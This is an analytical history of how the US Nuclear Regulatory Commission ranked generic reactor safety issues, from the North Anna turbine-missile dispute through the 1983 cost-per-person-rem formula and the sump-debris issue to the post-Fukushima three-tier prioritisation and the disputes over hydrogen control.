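The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the NRC's unfinished study was supposed to find out whether such estimates were cautious. Newer turbines were also larger, and nobody had run them long enough to know whether they failed less often. Assuming that a spinning disk broke into more pieces made a hit more likely but left each piece with less energy, because the disk's total energy was fixed. The group added that if these arguments were enough for North Anna, the staff could close the issue for every plant at once.

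The critics had the better case on the first two estimates, since the staff were relying on answers that the study had yet to provide. The staff's choice of 1 for P₃ was safer, because no study could find a higher probability. The critics accepted that this assumption was somewhat cautious, but nobody knew by how much, so nobody could say whether it made up for an error in the other two estimates.

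Before the board had decided, inspectors at several other plants found cracks in turbine disks from the manufacturer that had supplied North Anna. On 7 April 1980, the board let Unit 1 keep running and put off its final decision again (order reproduced in a memo to the commissioners, Fitzgerald (1980), in *Commission Review of ALAB-589*). It found that any cracks in the unit's turbine were unlikely to grow to a dangerous size before the refuelling shutdown in December. The owner had promised to inspect the turbine during that shutdown and had to tell the board immediately if its plans changed.

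The board admitted that it did not know why the disks were cracking so early. Even so, this was a better postponement than the one in PRDC's permit. It had an end date, there was a physical reason why harm was unlikely before then, and the inspection would produce evidence for the next decision.

The appeal board had found this problem on its own initiative, which the NRC's rules discouraged at the operating-licence stage. If nobody contested an operating licence, there might be no licensing board to check the staff's reasons. The NRC's lawyer guessed that about 70 percent of these proceedings were contested. In the rest, the public depended on the staff and the ACRS.

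### Categories A to D

The rulings required the staff to justify running each plant but did not settle which questions the NRC should work on first. People had been asking the ACRS about this, and in its report of 15 November 1977 the committee graded its pending items for the first time. It took its four categories from the NRC staff, who published their own plans under the same scheme in 1978.

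| Category | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Deserves priority in staff and money, because an early answer could make the public significantly safer or significantly affect licensing | Turbine missiles |
| B | Important for safety, but less so than A or with no need for an early answer | Pumps running too fast after a pipe break |
| C | Little direct or immediate importance for safety, but could improve understanding or licensing | Long-lasting seals on instruments |
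| D | Not worth the staff time or money | Automatic shutdown in earthquakes |

These grades brought the list closer to an order of work, but they still didn't measure urgency. Category A combined two reasons for hurrying, so an item could be placed there because it was holding up licences. The staff also planned according to grade, writing task descriptions and schedules for A items and mostly just listing the rest.

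The staff judged urgency earlier. According to the appendix to Schwencer's letter, they first asked whether each new concern needed immediate action. In 1975, for example, boiling water reactors had to run at reduced power because of wear in the metal boxes around their fuel. Other concerns got an interim measure, such as a change in operating procedures. A question went to long-term generic study only after the staff decided that plants could keep running in the meantime.

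That order was sensible, and it partly explains why the generic lists had no column for urgent items. But a question could become more urgent after passing this first check, as thermal shock did, and nobody would have learned of the change from its place on a list of long-term studies.

### Congress asks for a plan

On 13 December 1977, four weeks after the committee's report, Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. The section required the NRC to produce a plan for analysing "unresolved safety issues" and to carry out any corrective measures those issues needed. The plan was due on 1 January 1978, with progress reports every year afterwards. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text also wanted timetables, costs, and the priority of each issue with the reasons for it.

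The NRC met the deadline because it already had a programme for generic issues. That programme covered far more than Congress had asked about, and in 1978 the staff went through more than 130 issues to pick out the most important. To qualify, an issue had to:

- affect a number of plants,
- raise important questions about whether existing safety requirements were adequate,
- have no final resolution yet, and
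- involve conditions unlikely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants.

Seventeen issues met the definition, including failure to shut down, and the commissioners approved four more in 1981. Under the last condition, these were problems the staff could accept for now but did not expect to accept permanently, so no issue was supposed to stay on the list indefinitely.

The shorter list soon became more important than the four categories. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC moved staff and money from category A items to the work that followed the accident. Major reported in 1980 that only the unresolved safety issues would get any attention until that work wound down, so category A items that were not on the shorter list had to wait.

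The accident also reopened questions that the committee had closed. One was the control of hydrogen after a pipe break, which had been in Group I since 1972. The requirements assumed that emergency cooling would limit the hydrogen-producing reaction between hot fuel cladding and steam. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling was not allowed to work as intended, and the reaction produced far more hydrogen than the requirements had assumed. In September 1979 the committee reviewed its resolved and pending items and assigned many of them to subcommittees for another look.

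### Why the committee gave up its list

By 1980 the ACRS and the NRC staff were keeping separate lists of largely the same questions. Chester Siess, who had signed the 1972 letter as chairman, proposed merging the lists. Major noted that the committee would then no longer have to write its own reports but could still review each resolution as the staff reached it.

The ACRS agreed, and on 17 March 1981 it told the NRC's chairman that it would stop keeping a separate list. It considered the staff's programme mature enough to rely on, and the committee could still suggest new issues, follow progress and review the results. It also said that the staff's list adequately covered its own and that the two lists' priorities were closely parallel.

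The committee's and the staff's grades were fairly close. Major's memo has a single grade from each for 20 of the pending items. The two grades match for 12 items and are one step apart for another six. The widest gap was over emergency cooling for future plants. The committee wanted engineers to explore new approaches and graded the item A, while the staff graded it D.

That disagreement is a reason to regret the merger a little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's catalogue sorts 142 items into the four categories. Only three are in category D, and all three had been on the committee's list. The committee had given one of them a low grade and had already resolved another, so the staff were not simply discarding its concerns. But once the lists were merged, an outsider could no longer see at a glance where the committee thought the staff had ranked a question too low.

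The merger did save part-time advisers from duplicating a full-time staff's records, and the committee could still object in its letters. It also left the staff to rank the many generic issues outside the short list, and they adopted a scoring formula for this in 1983.

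## The NRC's scoring formula for safety issues, 1983 to 1999

The formula replaced a points system that the NRC staff had introduced in early 1979, soon after categories A to D. Each issue earned points for its importance to safety, its effect on the environment, its value to licensing, deadline pressure, and whether a fix would go into existing plants or only new ones. An issue could therefore gain points for reasons that had little to do with danger.

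According to the NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the generic issues programme, the staff thought the points were subjective but much better than what they had used before. After the accident at Three Mile Island raised many new generic issues, the staff decided that points were too subjective to rank them. They sent the commissioners a new method in 1981 and a refined version in April 1983, which the commissioners approved at the end of that year.

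The new method compared the risk a fix would remove with the cost of the fix. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a contractor, designed the calculations to take about two staff-weeks per issue. The NRC processed about 836 generic issues between 1983 and 1999, or roughly one a week. At that rate, two people working full time could have scored every issue, and many issues never needed a score.

### Dollars per person-rem

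Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's core per reactor-year. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ means an average of one such accident in 100,000 reactor-years. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is a unit of total dose across a group of people. If 1,000 people receive 1 rem each, or 10,000 people receive a tenth of a rem each, the total is 1,000 person-rem.

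The staff calculated a ratio, R:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- C is the total cost, in dollars, of developing the fix and installing it at every affected plant.
- N is the number of reactors affected.
- F is the reduction in accident frequency, per reactor-year.
- T is the average number of years the plants have left to run.
- D is the dose to the public from one accident, in person-rem.

N × F × T is the number of accidents the fix should prevent over the plants' remaining lives. Multiplying this by D gives the person-rem averted, so R is the cost of averting one person-rem, and a fix with a low R is good value.

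The inputs were rough. D usually came from a table of standard accidents, with doses ranging from 20 to 7.1 million person-rem. The table assumed 340 people per square mile around the plant, no evacuation, and the weather of Moline, Illinois. Using the same hypothetical site for every issue made the scores comparable, but the NRC cautioned that they were not reliable measures of absolute risk.

### HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or DROP

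The staff first sorted issues by safety significance, regardless of cost, in a step the NRC called a triage. If a fix would reduce core damage frequency by more than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the issue ranked HIGH. If the reduction was below 10⁻⁷, the staff dropped the issue. For issues between these limits, they compared R with a fixed threshold, which from September 1995 was $2,000 per person-rem.

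| Reduction in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10⁻⁴ | HIGH | HIGH |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | LOW | DROP |
| Less than 10⁻⁷ | DROP | DROP |

Cost could therefore move an issue by only one rank. The staff used a different measure of safety for some issues, such as public dose for those about the containment building. When an issue affected more than 30 plants, they also considered the total risk across those plants.

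The staff were to make strong efforts to reach the earliest practical solution to issues ranked HIGH. They also worked on MEDIUM issues if this did not interfere with the HIGH ones. Work on a LOW or DROP issue ended once the responsible office director approved the ranking, although the staff periodically checked whether new information had changed the case for a LOW issue.

Suppose a fix would reduce the frequency of a core damage accident by 5 in a million per reactor-year at 20 reactors, each with 20 years left to run. One such accident would give the public a dose of 1,000,000 person-rem. The fix would then avert:

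20 × (5 × 10⁻⁶) × 20 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 person-rem

The reduction of 5 × 10⁻⁶ falls in the middle row of the table. If the fix costs $3 million, R is $1,500 and the issue ranks MEDIUM. If it costs $6 million, R is $3,000, the issue ranks LOW, and work on it stops.

The staff could also reduce C by the value of the plant damage that a fix was expected to prevent. They valued the loss of a whole plant at about $2 billion. In this example the expected saving is 20 × (5 × 10⁻⁶) × $2 billion, or $200,000 a year, which is worth about $2.1 million over 20 years at the NRC's discount rate of 7 percent. If the $6 million did not already include this saving, subtracting it lowers R to about $1,940, and the issue is MEDIUM again. The decision to subtract the saving could therefore determine whether anyone worked on an issue near a priority threshold.

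### Raising the thresholds in 1993

An issue's rank also depended on the year the staff scored it. The NRC's *Appendix C* gives the thresholds used until mid-1993. Under these, an issue always ranked HIGH if it accounted for a large-scale core melt frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a tenth of the later figure for core damage. Any issue that reached 10 percent of a HIGH threshold ranked at least MEDIUM. In July 1993 the commissioners approved the higher thresholds, with a cost line of $1,000 per person-rem, which they doubled in September 1995. The same invented issue would have ranked as follows.

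| When the staff ranked it | Fix costs $3 million | Fix costs $6 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before mid-1993 | MEDIUM or HIGH | MEDIUM or HIGH |
| Mid-1993 to September 1995 | LOW | LOW |
| After September 1995 | MEDIUM | LOW |

The staff wanted higher thresholds because so much of their work had ended without new requirements. The NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993) reports that only 3 of the 27 resolved MEDIUM issues and about half of the resolved HIGH issues had led to regulatory action. Some plant owners had made improvements voluntarily while an issue was open, but for MEDIUM issues the gains were usually small.

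The Project on Government Oversight drew a different conclusion from similar figures. It counted 62 HIGH issues since 1984, 33 of which the NRC had closed without requiring anything, and argued that the agency used its lists to stall and then dismiss safety problems.

The counts alone can't show whether the 33 were false alarms. To find out, someone would have to check why each one was closed. The staff chose cautious estimates of risk when they were unsure, so some HIGH issues were bound to look less serious after study. HIGH issues also led to action more than four times as often as MEDIUM ones, which suggests that the ranks were informative.

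The NRC's evidence was also limited to issues that the staff had gone on to study, which normally excluded those they ranked LOW or DROP. The figures therefore showed how much work the old thresholds had wasted, but not how many real problems the new ones would miss.

### Urgent and uncertain issues

Some issues bypassed the ranking. If a problem needed immediate action, there was no time to score it, and the NRC generally sent the plants a Bulletin or an Order. The staff also left out unresolved safety issues, which already had high priority, and issues close to resolution, which were due for a fuller cost-benefit analysis anyway. The NRC also did not consider cost when it decided that a plant needed a change to provide adequate protection to the public.

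Handling urgent issues separately was sensible, because the formula has no term for urgency. F is a single figure covering the plants' remaining lives, so a danger concentrated in the next two years can have the same score as one that will not appear for fifteen years.

The staff could adjust a rank because of timing. For example, a design fix might be cheap before construction, much more expensive once the plant was largely built, and very expensive after it had started running. The 1956 Fermi permit had left PRDC with this problem.

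The staff could also raise an issue to HIGH if its estimate was unusually uncertain and the upper end of the range would indicate an important safety concern. In the worked example, suppose the best estimate of F is still 5 in a million but engineers cannot rule out 200 in a million. The upper figure is above 10⁻⁴, so the staff could rank the issue HIGH even if the fix cost $6 million.

That was a good rule for deciding what to study, because further work might show that the danger was real. But a reader who saw only the rank could not tell whether an issue was probably dangerous or merely poorly understood.

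The NRC called the numbers an aid to judgment, and it had good reasons. Many of the frequencies rested on engineering judgment, and the staff scored each issue separately even when several involved the same accident. The estimated benefits of resolving all the human-error issues may have added up to twice the total risk from human error, which is an impossible reduction.

The method's main advantage over points was that the staff had to write down their assumptions. Colleagues reviewed each analysis before the NRC published it, and the ACRS, the industry and the public could then dispute it.

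### The reactor committee's objections

The ACRS disputed some of the staff's proposed rankings. In March 1992 its chairman sent the staff the committee's views on 28 issues (Ward, 1992, *Proposed Priority Rankings of Generic Issues*). The committee accepted the staff's proposals for 24 of them, with comments on five of those.

Two of the comments were about the calculations. The committee agreed with a rank of MEDIUM for electrical leakage in instrument circuits but said the analysis relied on so many unsupported assumptions that its result "has little credibility". It also pointed out that, for a proposal to test protection systems more often, the staff had counted the benefit of the extra tests but not the risk from the unplanned shutdowns that such tests cause.

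The committee had a more basic objection to how the staff handled digital protection systems, which use computers to help decide when to shut a reactor down. The staff had classified the topic as a "licensing issue", a label for matters not directly related to public safety, so they never ranked it. Their stated reason was that digital technology would not change the safety of current plants. The committee called this an improper basis for the label, because the staff, the industry and the committee itself were all working hard to understand the technology's new safety implications, good and bad.

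The committee had the better argument. If experts are still working out whether a technology makes plants safer or more dangerous, its effect is unknown, but the staff had treated it as zero. The formula's allowance for uncertainty did not correct this, because it applied only to issues the staff agreed to rank.

The committee also wanted to raise two issues from DROP to HIGH. One was turbine missiles, which had troubled the appeal board at North Anna. The staff wanted to drop it because an earlier issue had covered it. The committee replied that manufacturers were now forging turbine rotors in a new way, and that an undetected flaw could grow until a rotor broke at normal speed. A turbine at Salem had run too fast in November 1991, and the committee wanted the staff to check their old assumptions against that event.

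The staff dropped another issue for much the same reason, and this time the committee agreed. The issue was whether flakes of paint or other fine debris could stop emergency cooling water from circulating. The staff considered this question settled by an issue that the NRC had closed in 1985, but within five years the question was open again.

### Issue 191: debris in the cooling water

If a large pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor (PWR), the escaping jet can strip insulation and paint from nearby surfaces. The water carries this debris to the sump, a low point in the containment building from which the emergency pumps draw water. If enough debris collects on the screen over the sump, the pumps may not get enough water to cool the core.

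The NRC designated sump blockage an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and closed the issue in October 1985 with new guidance. By the Project on Government Oversight's count, the problem came back four times over the next decade. Research on boiling water reactors found ways for debris to clog their strainers that the 1985 work had not considered, and experience at operating plants showed that paint coatings could fail. In September 1996 the NRC opened issue 191 to find out whether pressurized water reactors had the same problem.

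According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, the staff first considered the issue "nearly-resolved" because they had an action plan for it, and the programme's rules did not require a rank for issues with that status. The NRC ranked it HIGH in July 1998, though its history of the issue gives no score.

The rank was justified. The NRC's risk study *GSI-191* found that sump failure was likely enough at many plants to raise their total core damage frequency at least tenfold. For a plant that started at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a tenfold rise adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the threshold for an automatic HIGH.

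But a high rank did not lead to a quick answer. By September 2001, the target date for resolving the issue, the staff had finished only a general assessment, with calculations for 69 cases that represented the country's PWRs. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About PWR Sump Performance* described clogging as a plausible concern that needed further evaluation at each plant.

In June 2003 the NRC sent the plants a bulletin asking them to confirm that they met the existing rules or to describe what they were doing to reduce the risk in the meantime. All of them described interim measures. In 2004 the NRC required each plant to evaluate its sump, and by the end of 2005 all had committed to modify their strainers except three that had recently done so.

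The NRC's history gives several reasons why it took so long after that:

- Tests in 2004 and 2005 found that chemicals in the water could form solids, which might block a layer of fibres on the screen. The NRC then had to study the chemistry as well as the debris.
- Some plants relied on a supplier's tests to argue that a broken pipe would produce less debris. The NRC rejected the tests in 2010, and the industry ran new ones.
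- The industry wanted credit for the likelihood that operators would find a leak before a large pipe broke. The staff refused.
- Fibres that passed through the screen could collect in the core itself. Plants with little fibrous insulation could show that less than 15 grams would reach each fuel assembly, but others needed more tests or a risk analysis.

In December 2012 the commissioners approved three ways to close the issue. Plants that needed more time could have it if they took measures against blockage in the meantime. The documents in the NRC's *Closure of Generic Issue GI-191* came out in July 2019, nearly 18 years after the target date. The NRC closed the issue on the grounds that all the affected plants had installed larger strainers. Yet its history of the issue still lists twelve plants, including North Anna, where the effect of debris inside the reactor vessel "remains an open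 issue", not counting others that were due to shut down. Some of these entries may predate the closure.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had complained about the delay for years. Its *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #35* suggested that GSI (generic safety issue) might stand for "Geriatric Safety Issues". Lochbaum (2018), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Safety Dashbored*, used the NRC's public tracking page to show that the fixes were in place at fewer than half of the affected reactors. The NRC had verified the fixes at less than 35 percent of the affected reactors.

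These percentages probably overstate the danger that remained in 2018, because plants had taken interim measures and many had done much of the work. They are a fair measure of delay, though some of the delay came from scientific surprises, such as the chemistry.

The NRC's handling of the issue before 2003 is harder to defend. The issue had been ranked HIGH for almost five years before the NRC asked every plant what it was doing in the meantime. As with thermal shock, plants could have taken interim measures before the research was finished. The ranking gave the issue priority for staff time, but it did nothing to protect the plants while the staff worked.

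Other repairs were slow too. In the 1990s the Project on Government Oversight counted 76 high-priority improvements that plants had yet to make. Plants had reported another 389 as complete, but the NRC had not verified them.

### Screening since 1999

In June 1999 the NRC replaced the four ranks with a screening process, set out in its internal Management Directive 6.4. A staff panel first decided whether a proposed issue belonged in the programme. To qualify, the issue had to concern the adequate protection of the public, offer a substantial gain in safety, or involve a rule that burdened plants unnecessarily. The staff then studied the issues that passed. If an issue might affect adequate protection, they had to evaluate it promptly and start any interim measures it needed.

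The NRC revised the directive in January 2015, and the process now has three stages. The staff screen a proposed issue and then assess it in depth. If it passes the assessment, only then does the NRC call it a generic issue, and the office that regulates the affected plants carries out the solution. A public web page shows the progress of issues in the last stage and lists proposals that the staff have screened out.

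Applicants for certain new-reactor approvals must still propose solutions to any relevant issue with an old rank of MEDIUM or HIGH. The NRC treats an issue that has passed both screening and assessment as equivalent to HIGH.

The largest change is in how the programme handles uncertainty. Under the formula, great uncertainty could raise an issue to HIGH and so attract the research it needed. The same uncertainty can now keep an issue out, because 2007 plans for improving the programme excluded any issue whose importance the staff could not determine without long-term studies or experiments. The NRC described this exclusion as consistent with its existing procedure.

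The exclusion probably makes the programme faster, since the staff can settle the issues that remain. It is safe only if someone else does the research and brings the question back when there are results. Issue 191 might well have qualified even with the exclusion, because the 2001 calculations showed that clogging was plausible. A danger that nobody could estimate without years of experiments would have been less likely to qualify.

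## Three tiers after Fukushima, 2011 onwards

The NRC's screening process dealt with proposed issues one at a time, but in 2011 a single accident raised dozens. On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami cut off electric power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operators could not keep the fuel cool, three reactor cores melted, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings. Some American reactors had a similar design.

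A task force of NRC staff made 12 recommendations on 12 July. The commissioners then disagreed about how quickly to act on them, according to *NRC's Path After Fukushima* by Lyman (2011), who directed nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wanted a vote within 90 days, since the Commission could still give guidance at later steps such as rulemaking. Most of his colleagues wanted comments from the staff, the industry and other outsiders before voting.

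The majority prevailed, and on 19 August the Commission asked the staff for two papers. According to NucNet's *US Regulators Seeking Action on Japan Task Force Recommendations*, the staff had until 9 September to list the actions that should start "without unnecessary delay", and until 3 October to rank the rest. They had 18 months for the broadest recommendation, to find a better balance between risk analysis and defence in depth. Lyman thought six months was enough. He agreed that this recommendation was not urgent in itself, but argued that it could make the urgent ones easier to carry out.

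Lyman also worried that the NRC would negotiate endlessly with the industry. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered new security measures within five months, but then took nearly five years to agree with the industry's lobby group on what the orders meant. Four days after the Commission's August decision, an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design allowed for.

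### The criteria for each tier

Borchardt, the NRC's executive director for operations, presented the staff's ranking on 3 October in *Prioritization of Recommended Actions to Be Taken in Response to Fukushima Lessons* (2011). The staff first asked whether the task force had found an imminent hazard to the public, and agreed with the task force that it had not. They then judged how much each recommendation could improve safety and estimated how many people and which skills the work would need.

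| Tier | Criteria | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Should start without unnecessary delay, and enough staff are available, including those with critical skills | Recalculating earthquake and flood hazards; coping with long power failures; reliable vents for some containments; instruments for spent fuel pools |
| 2 | Cannot start in the near term, because it needs further technical assessment and alignment, depends on a Tier 1 item or lacks staff with critical skills, but does not need long-term study | Backup water for spent fuel pools; most of the remaining work on emergency preparedness |
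| 3 | Needs further staff study to support regulatory action, needs a shorter action to finish first, depends on critical skills being available, or depends on the task force's broadest recommendation | Hydrogen control; vents for other containments; fires and floods caused by earthquakes |

The NRC's *Staff Assessment and Prioritization of Near-Term Task Force (NTTF) Recommendations* explains why floods were in Tier 1. Plants had used different assumptions, and two reactors at the same site could have different design floods because they were licensed at different times. Some plants relied on sandbags and temporary walls. The staff also worried about a "cliff-edge" effect, in which slightly deeper water makes the consequences much worse.

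The staff estimated that the earthquake reviews would take about 30 full-time posts, including about 12 for specialists in probabilistic risk assessment. They estimated 20 for the flood reviews, including about 12 for hydrologists. Borchardt expected all the Tier 1 and Tier 2 work to need 30 posts in fiscal year 2012 and 90 in 2013. The 2012 budget then before Congress had no money for this work. The staff also did not want to take people away from other safety work, including the long-running problem of debris in cooling water.

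In the meantime, another Tier 1 item required plants to inspect their existing protection, such as watertight barriers and seals. These inspections did not depend on the new calculations.

### Urgency, ignorance and staffing under one label

An item could be in Tier 1 only if it was worth starting soon and the NRC had people to work on it. A shortage of specialists could therefore put an urgent item in a lower tier. Borchardt gave a reason for each of the ten entries in Tier 3, and the reasons were quite different.

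| Why the entry was in Tier 3 | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| It needed long-term evaluation | Fires and floods caused by earthquakes; vents for other containments; hydrogen control; additional emergency planning topics; decision-making, radiation monitoring and public education |
| It depended on another recommendation | Checking earthquake and flood hazards every ten years; changes to the NRC's oversight of plants; training on severe accidents |
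| It depended on scarce specialists | Better emergency planning for long power failures and for accidents at several reactors at once |
| It was related to another Tier 3 entry | The system that sends plant data to the NRC in an emergency |

The NRC could have moved emergency planning up the list by hiring or borrowing specialists, but not by doing more research. Training on severe accidents made more sense once the new procedures existed. Only five of the ten entries were on the list because the staff had to do their own long-term evaluation.

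The label "Tier 3", like a HIGH rank under the old formula, did not show why an item had been given it. It was good enough for managers deciding what their staff should start first. A list with separate entries for urgency, missing evidence and staff shortages would have been far more useful to anyone asking whether a plant should keep running in the meantime.

The staff did not apply the test of available skills very strictly. They put the earthquake and flood reviews in Tier 1, saying that enough skilled people were available, but in the same assessment they listed the limited supply of seismologists and hydrologists as a challenge. They probably gave the importance of the work more weight than the shortage. That was reasonable, but it makes it harder to see why the same shortage delayed other items.

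Waiting for another recommendation was also risky, because that recommendation might achieve little. The changes to the NRC's oversight depended on the broadest recommendation, which Lyman wanted to hurry. According to the NRC's *Staff Disposition of Recommendation 1 of the Near-Term Task Force Report* (2013), the staff eventually proposed three improvements that they expected to produce only "modest" gains in safety.

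### The orders of 2012 and the rule of 2019

The ACRS approved of the three tiers and their criteria. Its chairman, Said Abdel-Khalik, told the commissioners in November 2011 that fully understanding the accident would take many years, but that nothing learned later would make the recommended actions inappropriate (NRC transcript, *Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2011). This is a good test of whether study must come before action, because a regulator gains nothing by waiting for a result if no plausible result would change its decision.

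The commissioners approved the ranking in December 2011, and Congress told the NRC to work at least as fast as the staff had proposed. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders, which Borchardt (2012), in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*, had set out in draft:

- All plants needed equipment and strategies to keep fuel cool if they lost all alternating-current power and their normal source of cooling water, even at several reactors at once.
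- Boiling water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, two older and smaller designs, needed reliable vents. At Fukushima the operators could not work the vents properly, and the trapped pressure hindered their efforts to cool the cores.
- All plants needed better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools, where they store used fuel. At Fukushima, responders without reliable readings had feared that a pool had boiled dry.

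Each plant had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest. The NRC also asked plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards.

The vent order tested Abdel-Khalik's argument. The staff wanted plants to start work on the vents before the NRC had decided whether to require filters as well, although the industry warned that adding filters later might mean changing the design. In June 2013 the NRC replaced the order with a stricter one, which required vents that would still work in a severe accident. New analysis had changed the requirement, but plants still needed vents. Acting early may have meant repeating some design work, but that seems worthwhile for starting more than a year sooner.

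The speed left little time for outside advice. The ACRS reviewed the draft orders at its meeting of 8 to 10 March, but its letter is dated 14 March, two days after the NRC issued the orders. The staff responded formally in July in the NRC's *Disposition of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' Review of Proposed Orders* (2012). Most of the committee's comments asked for clarification, which the staff could still provide in their guidance to plants, but a more basic objection would have arrived too late.

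Tier 1 also included a rule on long power failures. The staff expected to need four and a quarter years to write it, which the ACRS considered too long. The Commission set a schedule of 24 to 30 months (NRC, 2012) but did not issue the final rule until 2019. Plants did not have to wait for the rule before improving their protection, because the orders were already in force.

In January 2019 the commissioners approved the final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which made the requirements for emergency strategies and pool instruments permanent. They split three to two over its contents. The staff's draft would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the earthquake and flood hazards they had recalculated since 2012. The majority removed this requirement and left the NRC to deal with the recalculated hazards plant by plant. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran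 objected that plants could go on preparing for hazards calculated decades earlier with poorer science.

The dissenters had a strong argument, because the NRC had put the recalculation in Tier 1 so that plants could upgrade their protection if the results showed a need. Deciding plant by plant can still lead to those upgrades, and it avoids imposing the same remedy on very different sites. But a common requirement would have made it easier for outsiders to check whether each plant had acted on its results.

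### Hydrogen and fire procedures

The overheated fuel at Fukushima produced hydrogen, as it had at Three Mile Island. Plants fill Mark I and Mark II containments with nitrogen so there is too little oxygen for hydrogen to burn. But at Fukushima the hydrogen escaped into the surrounding reactor building, which contains ordinary air.

In its letter of 13 October 2011, the ACRS concluded that filling the containment with nitrogen was not enough. Hydrogen could escape in so many ways that the committee considered this a concern for every plant with a Mark I or Mark II containment. It wanted the NRC to require controls in these reactor buildings similar to those at plants with the newer Mark III design, which use igniters to burn hydrogen off before much of it collects. For immediate action, it asked only that the staff start discussing near-term measures with the industry and others.

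The task force wanted plants to combine three sets of instructions, for emergencies, severe accidents and extensive damage. The committee also asked for fire procedures to be included, because actual fires had shown that operators find it difficult to follow several sets at once.

The staff put these requests through a process they had set up for ideas from outside the task force. A panel of senior advisers asked two questions about each one:

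- Is it a valid safety concern?
- Does it have a clear connection to the Fukushima accident?

If both answers were yes, technical staff developed a proposal, and a steering committee of senior managers assigned the issue to a tier. In February 2012, *Final Disposition of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' Review* (Borchardt, 2012) reported the results to the ACRS, with both requests in Tier 3.

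The staff had combined the hydrogen request with the task force's recommendation on hydrogen. They thought this needed further study and lessons from the new vents and from work abroad. They had grouped fire procedures with the study of fires caused by earthquakes. Neither of the panel's questions was about urgency, and a request's tier seems to have depended largely on which existing recommendation it resembled.

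On 13 March 2012 the ACRS (2012) accepted the screening process but rejected these two results. It wrote that putting hydrogen control in Tier 3 was "counter to their intent as near-term defense-in-depth measures". It also said fire procedures belonged in Tier 1, because combining them with the emergency procedures raised much the same problems as combining the other sets.

The committee was right about the fire procedures. Operators have to work from several sets of instructions at the same time whatever starts the fire, so a study of how earthquakes cause fires would not solve their problem. On hydrogen, the staff could reasonably say that they needed more evidence before requiring new equipment. But they did not need a long study to begin discussions, which was all the committee had asked them to do immediately.

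In June 2012 committee member Stephen Schultz raised both objections with the commissioners (transcript in the NRC's *Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2012). He said the committee would pay extra attention to the two items and wanted the staff to apply what they learned from those items to the Tier 1 work. In March 2014 the committee was still asking the NRC to give hydrogen control a higher priority, according to its slides for the NRC's *ACRS Meeting with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2014).

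In October 2015 the staff proposed to close the hydrogen question without new requirements. They argued that the improved vents would relieve containment pressure and so prevent massive leaks into the reactor building. The committee replied that hydrogen could escape in other ways, such as through failed bellows or through seals damaged by heat or radiation, and that enough might leak to burn while the pressure was still too low to require venting. The committee suggested that the staff examine all possible leaks before deciding against controls.

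The NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* gives the staff's 2016 answer. The staff cited tests from the 1980s on seals and scaled-down containments, and calculations of how hot a containment would get. If operators added water during a severe accident, the temperature should stay low enough for the seals to hold. In one simulation, the open vent kept the hydrogen in the containment below 30 kg in the long term.

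This was only a partial answer. The staff said their conclusions about hydrogen held if the operators succeeded in adding water and the containment stayed intact. The committee wanted defence in depth, which is supposed to help when a measure like that fails. The staff acknowledged that extra equipment could be useful in such accidents and that some other countries were installing it. But they estimated that it would help no more than other changes the NRC had already decided not to require because their benefit was too small. They closed the item for Mark I and Mark II plants.

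The NRC later cited the 2016 assessment when it considered a request to change its hydrogen rules. It found no new information or arguments that justified the change.

### Was "further study" a way to drop questions?

The Project on Government Oversight had accused the NRC of stalling safety problems on its earlier lists and then dismissing them, and the same accusation could be made about Tier 3. Work on hydrogen control, vents for other containment designs, and a proposal to move used fuel out of pools sooner all ended without new requirements beyond those from Tier 1. In a November 2015 letter to the NRC, the ACRS agreed with the staff that another group of open Tier 2 and Tier 3 recommendations needed no further regulatory action.

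Three items that the staff added to Tier 3 in February 2012 also support the charge. They were the size of emergency planning zones, supplies of potassium iodide (which protects the thyroid) more than 10 miles from a plant, and the transfer of used fuel. The task force had not recommended any of them, and the staff had already decided that the existing approach to all three was acceptable. The purpose of reviewing new information was to "confirm this conclusion" and gain additional insights.

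But the study of used fuel was a serious one. Many American pools hold fuel packed closely together. If an earthquake drained a pool, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material. Moving the older fuel into dry casks would leave less of it in the pool. The staff compared the two arrangements for groups of similar plants in the central and eastern United States, using two severe earthquakes. (They left western plants until the new earthquake calculations were complete.)

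In every base case, the costs of moving the fuel were well above the benefits. The risk of fatal cancer from a pool accident was about a hundred times lower than the limit in the NRC's safety goals. In several of the high estimates, however, the benefits far exceeded the costs. Under the NRC's old scoring formula, an upper estimate like that could have been a reason to rank the issue high.

The ACRS thought the high estimates exaggerated the benefits of moving the fuel. The staff had assumed that emergency equipment would work only in a pool with less fuel, which cut the frequency of a release from such a pool by a factor of 19. The committee saw no justification for this, because the equipment works regardless of how tightly the fuel is packed. The staff had also used the properties of a weaker steel than the one in the pool liners. Correcting both choices strengthens the case for leaving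 the fuel in the pools. The committee's support is somewhat more credible because it had spent years disagreeing with the same staff over hydrogen.
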